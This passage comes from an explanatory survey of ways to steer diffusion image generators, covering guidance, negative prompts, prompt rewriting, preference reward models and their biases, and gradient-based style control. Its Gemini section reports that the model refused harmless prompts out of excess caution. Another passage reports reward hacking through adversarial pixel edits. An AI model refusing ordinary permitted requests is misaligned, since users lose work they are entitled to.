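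- Correct: p(x_t) · E[p(y | x_0)^w | x_t]
- Guidance: p(x_t) · (E[p(y | x_0) | x_t])^w

The two factors agree at w = 1. If half of the clean images behind a noisy one certainly fit the prompt and half certainly do not, the correct factor is 0.5 at every w, but the guidance factor is 0.5^w, or about 0.03 at w = 5. Guidance gives far too little weight to noisy images that could still go either way, and in this case it pushes away from them w times too strongly.

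Chidambaram and colleagues studied two classes that never overlap. Each image's probability of having the label is either 1 or 0, and raising these values to a positive power doesn't change them, so the tilted distribution is the same at every positive w. Yet even when the network's predictions are perfect, guided samples cluster near the edge of their class farthest from the other class. For two classes on separate stretches of a line, they prove that nearly all samples land in a strip at the far end. The chance of landing elsewhere falls exponentially with w, while the strip narrows slowly, roughly as 1/√(ln w). For two overlapping bell curves centered at −1 and 1, almost all samples guided toward the right-hand curve land beyond √(w − 1) when w is large.

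For the harbour example, the analogous outcome would be a run of unmistakable woodblock prints, with the subtler ones missing.

Prediction errors make this worse, because at high scales a sample can swing past the edge of its class before it returns, into regions where the network has had little training data. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed cases in which an arbitrarily small average error, combined with a large enough scale, leaves samples entirely outside the data distribution. They suggest using the largest scale that avoids the swing, which was w = 4 for both a toy distribution and handwritten digits. On ImageNet no swing appeared even at 25, so they chose the largest scale that kept pixel values in the valid range, which was 5.

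The theorems cover two classes of one-dimensional data at large w, a much simpler setting than photographs. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extended the analysis to many classes in high dimensions and found the crowding only in what it calls surface classes, which include both classes in a two-class example. The mismatch itself is more general. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found it at every guidance scale above ordinary prompting in models that fill in hidden symbols instead of removing noise.

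### Steering away from unwanted content

Guidance moves an image away from whatever produced the "unconditional" prediction, and that need not be an empty prompt. A negative prompt puts a description of the unwanted content there:

prediction = negative + w (positive − negative)

Users need negative prompts because diffusion models often fail to leave out what an ordinary prompt tells them to exclude, as *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) notes. Models that generate an image in one step cannot use classifier-free guidance directly, so they did not originally support negative prompts.

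Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, examined when prompts take effect in Stable Diffusion 2 by tracking which parts of the image the network associated with each word over 30 denoising steps. The network linked "glasses" to the woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the positive prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The network makes a separate prediction for each prompt, and the two are combined only by subtraction, so the negative prompt cannot act on a face until the positive prompt has started to produce it.

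Applying a negative prompt too early can add the object it is meant to remove. In one case, using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first few steps put glasses on a face that would otherwise have had none. Ban and colleagues had more success applying the negative prompt from steps 5 to 15. As judged by GPT-4V, this removed the object about 85% as often as applying it over all 30 steps, and it usually kept the rest of the picture closer to the original. With both methods, the object remained in more than a third of cases. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) instead adjusts the strength of the negative prompt at each step, reducing it to zero when the prompt is unrelated to the image.

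Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same principle to violence, nudity and other content that a provider wants to exclude. At each step, it adds a third prediction, conditioned on a written list of such content, and pushes the image away from that prediction only at positions where the user's prompt is leading toward it. The developer can delay the push by several steps so that the layout forms first. Images from harmless prompts should change little. But the protection is part of the sampling code, so anyone who runs an open model can switch it off.

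### Rewriting the prompt

Early users of Stable Diffusion learned to add phrases such as "highly detailed" or "trending on artstation". Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, automated this with Promptist, a small language model that rewrites prompts for a frozen image generator. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 360,000 pairs, each matching a plain prompt with a version that an experienced user had written. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward in three parts:

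- the gain in a predicted aesthetic score over images from the original prompt;
- a penalty if the CLIP similarity between the new images and the original prompt falls below 0.28;
- a KL penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned language model, which plays the same role as the divergence in the tilting objective but applies to words.

On prompts from real users, the aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26, compared with 5.87 for the users' own elaborated prompts. The CLIP similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Under the formula, a similarity of 0.26 subtracts 0.4 points, about half of the 0.79 gained in aesthetics, so the total reward still rose. People also preferred the resulting images. But some rewrites changed the request. For example, the rewriter added "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration" to "The roof is wet from the rain", which would not suit a user who wanted a photograph.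 *NeuroPrompts* (2023) trained a similar rewriter with PickScore, a reward model of human preferences.

*Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues, 2024) introduces OPT2I, which improves prompts without training any model. It generates four images from the user's prompt and scores how well they match it. A language model is then given the five best prompts so far, with their scores, and proposes five new ones. This loop runs for up to 30 rounds. OPT2I always scores images against the original prompt, so rewording cannot make the task easier. The better prompts often describe a neglected object in more detail or move it to the front of the prompt.

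Mañas and colleagues reported that OPT2I improved consistency by up to 12.2% on everyday captions and 24.9% on difficult prompts, without the loss of diversity seen at high guidance scales. However, a full run takes about 600 images, and much of the gain comes from trying many prompts. In one comparison on everyday captions, choosing the best of the same number of random paraphrases improved consistency by 9.96%, compared with 11.88% for OPT2I.

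Commercial systems such as DALL-E 3 and Qwen-Image-2.0 usually rewrite the prompt once, without searching over alternative wordings. The GenOlympiad results showed that this can help or hurt, depending on the prompt.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app, three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) described historically inaccurate pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to draw white people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players, but that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also wrote that the model had become far more cautious than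 Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant rewriting prompts, changing weights or something else. Whichever it was, Google's error was to pursue variety even when the prompt already determined who should appear, which made the images less accurate. Showing a range of people is a good goal for "a football player" but a bad one for a prompt that specifies a historical setting, so a reward for variety has to take the prompt into account.

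### Conditions the model never learned

Dhariwal and Nichol acknowledged that classifier guidance needed labelled data. Classifier-free guidance replaces labels with captions, which cover far more, but it still depends on what the model learned from them. Its implicit classifier is the difference between two of the model's predictions. If the network predicts nearly the same image for "four cups" as for "five cups", that difference contains almost no information about the count, and multiplying it by 7.5 doesn't help. A better prompt can only select among distinctions that the network already makes. A user also can't type in one person's taste, the output of a counting program or the exact look of a particular painting, unless the developer trained the model to accept such inputs.

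## From 2022: reward models trained on human choices

People who can't describe the look they want can usually say which of two pictures comes closer to it. A reward model turns many such choices into a score. Most reward models for images rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and gives the probability that a person will choose image A over image B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

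Equal scores predict an even split. If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. With a gap of 3 points, it is 95%.

Training usually starts from a network that can already relate images to text. The developer gives it a prompt, two images and a person's choice between them, then adjusts its weights to make that choice more probable. The penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the network assigns to that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen image 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen image 1 point below.

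Under the formula, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a person prefers A to B. At α = 1, it is also the factor by which tilting multiplies the ratio of A to B. If the base model generates A and B equally often and 73% of people prefer A, the tilted distribution has 2.7 of A for every B at α = 1, and 7.4 at α = 0.5.

Only the gaps between a reward model's scores are meaningful. People compare images made from the same prompt, so their choices don't establish whether a portrait that scores 9 is worse than a harbour that scores 11. A large gap means only that nearly everyone would pick the same image, though they may not care much about the difference.

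### From CLIP to HPSv2

CLIP scores a picture against its prompt without using human choices. It converts each into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The score measures whether the picture has roughly the right content, but it is a poor measure of the picture's quality.

The LAION aesthetic predictor of 2022 has the opposite gap, because it does not take the prompt as input. It is a small linear model that uses CLIP's description of an image to predict how highly people would rate it. The training ratings came from one collection of photographs and one of generated images, and people rated each image separately instead of comparing two. An attractive picture of a cat therefore gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or for four cups. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising this score for a prompt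 about a fly produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. The predictor's influence extends beyond steering, because Stable Diffusion's developers used it to filter their training images.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data-labelling company and showed them 4 to 9 images for each of 8,878 prompts written by users. The annotators rated every image for agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the set. These rankings yielded 136,892 pairs of images. On held-out prompts, the reward model trained on these pairs agreed with the annotators' choices 65.1% of the time, nearly as often as two annotators agreed with each other (65.3%). The aesthetic predictor agreed with them 57.4% of the time and CLIP 54.8%.

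Those annotators judged images made from other people's prompts. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where users typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The researchers made PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP on 583,747 of these choices from 4,375 users. It scored 70.5% at predicting users' choices on 500 held-out examples, with half a point given when only one of the user and the scorer declared a tie. Random guessing and the aesthetic predictor both scored 56.8%.

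Friends and colleagues of the researchers scored 68.0%, 2.5 points below PickScore, which led Kirstain et al. to describe PickScore as superhuman. That description is generous, because a gap of this size on 500 examples could easily be chance and, as the paper acknowledges, the human raters did not know what the users had in mind. PickScore also sometimes scores the prettier picture higher when the other follows the prompt better.

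*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2 and a dataset of 798,090 pairwise choices. The choices came from 57 contractors with no special training in art, who ranked images from several generators along with some real photographs. Their guidelines generally put image quality ahead of agreement with the prompt. Wu and colleagues also used ChatGPT to remove style words from users' prompts, because 28.5% of the prompts in their source contained "artstation". This made the prompts clearer, but it probably left HPSv2 with fewer examples of people judging whether an image has the requested style.

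HPSv2 agreed with held-out choices 83.3% of the time, and one annotator agreed with another 78.1% of the time. These figures are much higher than ImageReward's mainly because the test is easier, since many pairs compare an image from a good generator with one from a bad generator. Annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 62% when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2. Steering compares images that one base model made from one prompt, so the choices are usually of the harder kind.

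### HPSv3 and vision-language judges

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared the main scorers on four sets of held-out human choices. The table shows the percentage of choices on which each scorer agreed with people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with another, taken from the three papers described above.

| Test set | CLIP | LAION aesthetic predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Another person |
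|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.1 | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 65.3 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 | 68.0 |
| HPSv2 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 | 78.1 |
| HPSv3 | 48.6 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 | n/a |

PickScore and HPSv2 have each partly learned the habits of the people whose choices they were trained on. Among the older scorers, PickScore does best on choices from its own app's users, and HPSv2 does best on choices from its own contractors. HPSv2's accuracy drops to 63.8% on the app users' choices, only 3 points above plain CLIP.

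HPSv3 was trained on 1.17 million comparisons, including images from 16 generators, high-quality photographs, and choices Midjourney users made for themselves. Outside the Midjourney part, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair. The scorer uses Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and outputs a range for each score instead of a single number. When the ranges are wide, the predicted preference moves toward 50%. Most of the improvement came from the larger network. Accuracy on the HPSv3 test was 63.5% starting from CLIP, 66.3% with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, and 76.9% with the 7-billion-parameter version. The ranges added only 0.6 points.

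In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report still higher accuracies for two newer scorers: 87.6% for ICT, which focuses on how well an image matches the text, and 88.5% for HP, which focuses on preference. An HPS model reached 72.9% on the same data. Some of the human choices in that data come from a dataset introduced in the same 2025 paper as ICT, so ICT may have an advantage too. Even when two scorers are accurate, one score can rise while the other falls. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator to raise its CLIP score alone, that score rose by 7.3% and ICT's by 6.2%, while HP's fell by 4.4%.

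A developer can also skip the training and ask a general vision-language model which of two images is better. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used Qwen3-VL to decide which image fitted a prompt, and its agreement with human raters was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5-Chat made the same choice as Qwen3-VL in 85% of pairs. To change the criterion, the developer only has to reword the question. But a closed model supplies no gradient, so it can't be used with steering methods that need one.

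### Looks that raise the score

*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright lighting, dense detail and vivid color. One of the study's models, trained on HPSv2 scores, produced images with too much of all three. Combining several scorers gave more balanced pictures. HPSv2's preferences fit the example of the astronaut on a horse, where the HPSv2 score kept rising with the guidance scale while the picture degraded.

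Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced another bias, toward attractive faces, to the people making the choices. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated every face, although half were real photographs. The analysis compared only the two real faces in each set, so flaws in generation could not affect it. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked about image quality (p = 0.0018), and more strongly when they asked for aesthetic preference.

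To test whether scorers had learned this, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces for 40 attributes at four strengths each, producing 16,000 images. Of the 40 attributes, "attractive" correlated most strongly with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and a 2024 scorer called MPS (0.49). Its correlation with ImageReward's scores was only 0.30, possibly because the instructions for ImageReward's annotators included the least about personal taste.

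These edits exaggerate the effect. On ordinary portraits from five generators, the correlations for the four most affected scorers were between 0.07 and 0.35. But steering changes images in whatever way raises the score, so even a modest correlation can dominate the result. When Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 to steer the generator PixArt-α with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

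They also tested a repair, which adjusts each score by a multiple of the face's predicted attractiveness. When they used 1,000 images to set the multiple, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The repair suits prompts that don't mention attractiveness, since it would otherwise remove something the user asked for.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for demographic bias using sets of images designed to differ only in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally scored images of White people highest, and CLIP generally scored images of Black people lowest. VQAScore, which uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether an image matches the text, gave higher scores to images of White people when the text was positive and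 to images of Black people when it was negative. For prompts that named occupations, scores correlated with the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics.

Differences that look small in a ranking had large effects on generation. Abdel Magid and colleagues started from images of Black people and adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward model's score, using prompts that did not specify race. When the score came from ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled the person White in more than 80% of the resulting images. In a separate test whose prompts specified race and gender, PickScore increased the share of sexualized images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Random mistakes by the automatic classifiers of race and nudity would not produce shifts this large in one direction.

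### Dark, plain and ugly images

Sometimes a user wants a murky photograph or a miserable face. Guo and colleagues tested whether scorers account for such requests. They took 300 everyday captions and had a language model rewrite each one to request qualities that people usually rate as bad, such as poor lighting or clashing colors. They generated images from both versions and used Qwen3-VL to identify which image in each pair better fit the rewritten prompt. They then gave each pair to the scorers together with that prompt.

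HPSv3, the scorer that best predicts average taste, was the worst at recognizing departures from it. It gave the better-fitting image the higher score in only 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance. HPSv2.1 did so in 57% of pairs, ImageReward in 76% and PickScore in 85%. CLIP reached 91%, so a small network could interpret these prompts. Training on human choices seems to have made the other scorers give less weight to the prompt.

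An ugly image might have scored badly because the generator made mistakes, so Guo and colleagues ran a narrower test in which they edited only the emotion in a picture of a happy person. HPSv3 scored the edited version above the happy one 19% of the time when the prompt asked for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, an image-text matching model with no preference training, did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

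They also collected 2,928 real photographs with apparently deliberate effects such as blur, grain or odd exposure. For each one, they generated a clean image of the same subject from a prompt that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both images against the full prompt, which included the effect, and gave the clean image 5.9 points more on average. Taken at face value, the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into a prediction that 997 in 1,000 people would choose the clean image.

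### Whose taste, and the case for an average

HPSv3's training data partly explain these results. Annotators qualified only if they matched the consensus of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and Ma and colleagues kept only the annotated pairs on which confidence exceeded 95%. These filters make the labels reliable, but Guo and colleagues object that they also discard the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes. Nearly 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. The contractors behind HPSv2 were similarly young, with only 7 of the 57 aged 35 or above.

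*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited the LAION predictor and concluded that it reflects "imperial, realist, and male aesthetic sensibilities". The predictor's preferences have also influenced later scorers. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to select the top 10% of photographs in each category as the highest-quality images in HPSv3's data.

Wu and colleagues argue that although individual preferences vary, averaging them reveals a general tendency. In their data, one annotator agreed with another 78.1% of the time and with the average ranking 85.0% of the time. A scorer that has learned the average can therefore predict a stranger's choice better than another stranger can, which makes it a sensible default when a prompt doesn't specify how the image should look.

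Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste by default, but they object when that default overrides an explicit request. They add that users may gradually adjust their requests to what the system will produce. They also argue that developers can offer both, because Google's Nano Banana makes conventionally attractive pictures and still follows prompts for ugly ones. Defaulting to general taste is defensible when a prompt leaves the look open, but it doesn't justify marking down a dark picture when the user typed "dark".

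Averages also fail when users' tastes conflict. Suppose half of all users prefer vivid colors by 2 points and the other half prefer muted ones by 2 points. A scorer trained on everyone's choices learns a gap of zero and predicts each person's choice no better than a coin toss. A scorer given each user's group would be right 88% of the time.

### Learning one person's taste

A separate network for each user would need far more choices than anyone is willing to make. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, get around this by scoring every image on the same 50 visual dimensions and learning only how much each user cares about each one:

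r_u(x) = λ_1 s_1(x) + λ_2 s_2(x) + … + λ_50 s_50(x)

The s values are the same for every user, while the λ values are specific to user u. To find the dimensions, a vision-language model labelled 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as art style, palette and mood. A second network compressed those labels to 50 numbers, and a third learned to score new images on them.

A user's weights can then be fitted with a small Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a user's weights are −1.2 for saturation and 0.8 for fine detail, and image A is 1 point less saturated than image B and half a point more detailed. A scores 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 higher than B, which predicts that this user will choose A 83% of the time. For users who have made few choices, the method starts from weights fitted to everyone and penalizes large departures from them.

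Bai and colleagues tested this on 631 Pick-a-Pic users and held out 50 choices from each. Personal weights predicted about 77% of the held-out choices, compared with roughly 70% for one set of weights shared by all users. The gain was at least 5.5 points in every group, including the 66 users with only 11 to 20 training choices. Some of this accuracy may come from repeated images, because the Pick-a-Pic app keeps the winning image on screen for the next comparison, so the same picture can appear in both a user's training choices and the held-out ones.

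Predicting choices between existing images is easier than making a new one that the user will like. Bai and colleagues used the personal rewards to adjust the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and GPT-5.5 judged the results against a profile built from ten of each user's past choices. It picked the personalized image over the ordinary one in 63.0% of comparisons. Scores from general scorers such as PickScore and HPS did not differ consistently between the two, so the images had probably moved toward individual tastes without becoming better or worse overall.

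A competing method needed only four past choices per user. It had a vision-language model summarize them and fine-tuned the generator to use the summary. The resulting images won 58.5% of comparisons with the ordinary images. Adding the written summary to the prompt, without a reward model, produced images that won 55.7%. The users never saw these images, so the percentages depend on how well GPT-5.5 can infer a person's taste from ten choices.

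## From 2022: following the reward's gradient, and copying a style from a reference image

Reward models such as HPSv2 and PickScore are trained on finished images, so their scores are unreliable on an image that is still mostly noise. Training every new scorer on noisy images, as Dhariwal and Nichol did with their classifier, takes a lot of compute. Bansal, Chu and colleagues note in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) that OpenAI researchers had to retrain CLIP from scratch on noisy images before using it for guidance. From 2022, researchers instead applied existing scorers, unchanged, to the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. Any differentiable scorer, such as a face recognizer or an object detector, could then steer a frozen model.

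### How the gradient reaches the noisy image

Chung and colleagues designed Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) in 2022 to restore damaged photographs. If y is the damaged photograph and f is the operation that damaged it, such as blurring, the reward is

r(x) = −‖y − f(x)‖² / (2σ²)

where σ is the amount of noise in y. A candidate scores well if damaging it in the same way reproduces y. At each denoising step, the sampler does the following:

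1. It runs the denoising network on x_t to get the average clean image D(x_t). In a latent model, it then decodes this into a picture.
2. It computes the reward of that picture, r(D(x_t)).
3. It works backward through the reward function, the decoder and the denoising network to find how a small change to x_t would alter the reward.
4. It takes the ordinary denoising step and adds the gradient from step 3, multiplied by a chosen strength.

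The third step takes the most computation because it runs backward through the network, while generating an image normally needs only forward runs. *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) points out that the backward pass can add a lot of time and memory. It also makes the correction depend on which parts of the image are still undecided. By the chain rule, the correction equals the reward's gradient at D(x_t) multiplied by (a_t/b_t²) times the covariance of the clean images that could lie behind x_t. If all of those images have the same sky, the correction does not change the sky. Some methods replace the covariance with a single number, as Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*. This avoids the backward pass through the denoising network, but the correction no longer distinguishes the decided parts of the image from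 the undecided ones.

Bansal and colleagues extended the approach from blurs and masks to many kinds of neural networks. They found that the gradient from step 3 sometimes produced a realistic picture that didn't meet the goal, and that strengthening it made sampling unstable. So they added a second correction, called backward guidance, which changes the clean estimate directly over several gradient steps until the estimate scores well. If the total change is Δ, the sampler subtracts (a_t/b_t)Δ from the predicted noise, which keeps the noisy image consistent with the new estimate. These gradient steps take little compute because they pass through the scorer but not the denoising network.

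They also repeated each denoising step several times, adding fresh noise after each attempt to return to the same noise level. This let the denoiser repair odd-looking regions that the guidance introduced.

With these tools, the same Stable Diffusion model followed a segmentation map, a photograph of a face, a set of labelled boxes or a style image. A model trained only on ImageNet needed backward guidance to follow the boxes. Without it, the wrong objects appeared or objects were in the wrong places. The evidence is a set of example pictures, so it's hard to say how often the method works. The method also needs tuning. The strength setting was 6 for style and 20,000 for faces, because each scorer has its own scale, and the number of repeats ranged from 2 to 10.

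### The purple car

The value function requires the average of exp(r/α) over all the clean images that x_t could become. DPS and Universal Guidance use the reward of the average image instead:

E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t] ≈ exp(r(E[x_0 | x_t])/α)

Suppose a noisy image will become either a red car or a blue car, with equal probability. In red, green and blue values, the two colors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is purple. If the reward is 4 for a purple car and 0 for any other, the approximation gives this noisy image a value of 4, although both possible outcomes have a reward of 0. If the reward is instead 4 for a red or blue car and 0 for a purple one, the approximation gives 0 and the true value is 4.

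The approximation also fails for simpler rewards. Suppose the reward is 4 times the car's redness, α = 1, and the car ends up red with probability p. The average image has redness p, so the approximate value is 4p, while the true value is log(p·e⁴ + 1 − p). Guidance depends on how fast the value rises with p.

| Probability of red | True value | Approximate value | True slope | Approximate slope |
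|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 34.9 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 3.99 | 3.96 | 1.0 | 4 |

When red is rare, the approximate push is almost nine times too weak. When red is nearly certain, it is four times too strong.

The push can also be far too strong early on. Karan, Shah and Chen (2025) note in *ReGuidance* that DPS misses the tilted distribution even when the clean data follow a standard bell curve and the measurement y is the clean value plus noise with standard deviation σ. The correct gradient is then a_t(y − a_t x_t)/(σ² + b_t²), with a_t² + b_t² = 1. DPS leaves out b_t², the remaining uncertainty about the clean value, so its push is 65 times too strong when σ = 0.1 and b_t = 0.8. Developers usually tune the strength by hand, which can offset this kind of error on average but can't correct it separately for each image and step.

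The approximation improves as the noise falls, because fewer clean images are consistent with the noisy one. It is least reliable near pure noise, when the sampler determines the overall layout.

An obvious fix is to score several random variations of the average image. Song and colleagues (2023) did this by adding Gaussian noise to D(x_t) and averaging over the copies. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, argue that this works in one dimension but fails for images. Image space has so many dimensions that nearly all the noisy copies lie at about the same distance from the average, in a thin shell that may contain no realistic images. If the average image shows a purple car, for example, the noisy copies show the same purple car with grain.

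Restoration has better options when the damage is linear, such as masking or a known blur. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) splits the image into directions, then uses the measurement where it is clear and the base model elsewhere. Rewards for style or human preference don't have this linear structure.

### Misleading gradients

A tiny change to a picture can greatly alter a neural network's output. A sampler that follows a scorer's gradient may find such changes, called adversarial, which raise the score without making the picture look more like the target. Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, to steer a diffusion model toward an indigo bird. In one failed run, the classifier's error still fell to a low level.

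To see what the classifier contributed, they removed the diffusion model, started from a random background and followed the classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps. A classifier trained on noisy images produced something that resembled the target bird, while ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable.

Their explanation is that training on noisy images smooths the classifier. They prove that if the error never exceeds C, averaging it over noise with standard deviation σ_t limits the slope of the averaged error to about 0.8C/σ_t. A classifier trained on clean images has no such limit, so its gradient can be large in directions that hardly change the picture.

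Shen and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to shift, resize, recolor or partly cover copies of the clean estimate and average the gradient over them. This smooths the scorer with far fewer copies than Gaussian noise would need. The second is the Polyak step size, which divides the gradient by the square of its length, so the sampler takes longer steps where the score is nearly flat. It helped most when the goal was far from what the base model usually makes, such as a left-turned face when the model mostly generates right-turned ones.

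They added both to an existing method, FreeDoM, and tested it on faces that had to match a sketch. The average distance from the sketch fell from 34.2 to 30.4, and FID improved from 52.2 to 41.3. Universal Guidance had a distance of 52.2 and an FID of 47.2. On text prompts, the CLIP score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. The researchers steered with one CLIP model and measured with a larger one, which makes an adversarial gain less likely, though the two models may share some weaknesses. None of the methods could follow prompts with phrases such as "left to" or "below", because CLIP is poor at judging position. Even with both remedies, this kind of guidance needs more network runs than classifier-free guidance.

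### Filling in most of a picture

The denoiser approximation is least reliable when the reward provides little information about the correct image. Karan and colleagues covered a 191-by-191-pixel box in 256-by-256 ImageNet pictures, hiding about 56% of each. Existing methods could earn a high reward by matching the visible border, but they filled the box with unrealistic content.

ReGuidance starts from one of these flawed results. It runs the base model's ODE backward, with no reward, to find the starting noise that would have produced that result. It then runs DPS forward from that noise.

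In the results below, CMMD measures how unrealistic the images are, and LPIPS measures how different they look from the original photographs. Lower is better for both.

| First attempt | CMMD before | CMMD after | LPIPS before | LPIPS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPS | 1.103 | 0.628 | 0.418 | 0.376 |
| DDRM | 1.164 | 0.616 | 0.426 | 0.372 |
| DPS | 0.720 | 1.107 | 0.393 | 0.386 |

Realism improved greatly for the restoration methods DAPS and DDRM but worsened when the first attempt came from DPS itself. The second run also has to use the ODE, because the SDE adds fresh noise at each step, which weakens the link to the chosen starting point. With the SDE, the DAPS figures were 0.815 and 0.470.

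Karan and colleagues prove that, for two simple mixtures of bell curves, the procedure raises the reward or, when the reward is already at its maximum, moves the result closer to one of the peaks. They tested ReGuidance only on restoration, with 100 images per task, so it is unclear how much it would help with a reward for style or taste.

### Measuring style from one picture

Users often find a style easier to show than to describe. To turn a reference image into a reward, a developer needs a measure that depends on brushwork and palette but not on the picture's subject.

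The Gram matrix, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge used for style transfer in 2016, does this by discarding location. An image-recognition network contains many feature detectors, called channels, which each give a number at every position in the picture. Each entry in the matrix is for a pair of channels, and is the sum of the products of their two numbers at each position. Suppose one channel responds to dark outlines, with values of 1, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions, and another responds to flat color, also with 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their entry is 2. Rearranging the four positions leaves it at 2, but if the flat color appears only where there are no outlines, the entry drops to 0. The matrix records which textures and colors occur together. The reward is minus the distance between the Gram matrices of the new image and the reference.

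Bansal and colleagues used CLIP instead and rewarded similarity between its descriptions of the generated image and the reference. But CLIP's description also covers the subject, so a reference painting of a house may lead to more houses. In *RB-Modulation*, Rout, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a style descriptor called CSD, a network built specifically to compare styles.

### Style as a control problem

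Rout and colleagues treat denoising as a vehicle to be steered to a destination. At each step, the sampler adds a push u_t to the noisy image, and the aim is to choose pushes that minimize

total effort + γ ‖Ψ(reference) − Ψ(x_0)‖²

The effort is the sum of ½‖u_t‖² over the steps, Ψ is the style descriptor, and γ sets how much style matters. The effort has the same role as the divergence in the tilting objective.

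The practical algorithm drops the effort term and keeps only the style term. Rout and colleagues arrive at it by solving simplified versions of the problem and letting γ go to infinity. At each step, the sampler starts with u = 0, adjusts it over several gradient steps to bring the style of D(x_t + u) closer to the reference, and then denoises from x_t + u. This is close to Universal Guidance with a better measure of style, and it relies on the same denoiser approximation. Only the number and size of the gradient steps limit how far the image can move. For large models, a second version avoids the backward pass through the denoising network by searching for a clean picture that has the right style and stays near D(x_t).

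Chang, Kim and Ye (2025), in *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control*, keep the effort term and avoid the approximation. Their method edits an existing picture. It runs the ODE backward from the picture to a chosen noise level and records the path. It then computes the reward's gradient on the finished image, carries it back through every step of the path, adjusts all the pushes and runs the path again. An ODE path has only one ending, so the reward is always computed on an actual candidate image rather than an average of several possible images. However, a single edit takes several passes over the whole path.

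In one test, they edited 300 images to raise the ImageReward score, which averaged 0.15 at the start. Changing the pixels directly along the gradient raised it to 1.91 but lowered the HPSv2 score from 0.239 to 0.225 and left visible artifacts, a clear case of reward hacking. Trajectory control raised ImageReward to 1.89 and HPSv2 to 0.253. Inverting the image and then applying DPS raised ImageReward to only 1.60 and lowered HPSv2 to 0.232.

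The pattern was similar for style, with the Gram matrix as the reward. Trajectory control cut the distance to the reference from 12.2 to 5.0. Changing the pixels directly brought it to 4.9 but did worse on two measures of style that had not guided the edit. In a study where 42 participants rated several kinds of edit, trajectory control scored 3.67 out of 5 for achieving the goal and 3.36 for quality, compared with 3.28 and 3.12 for DPS.

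### Shared attention and content leakage

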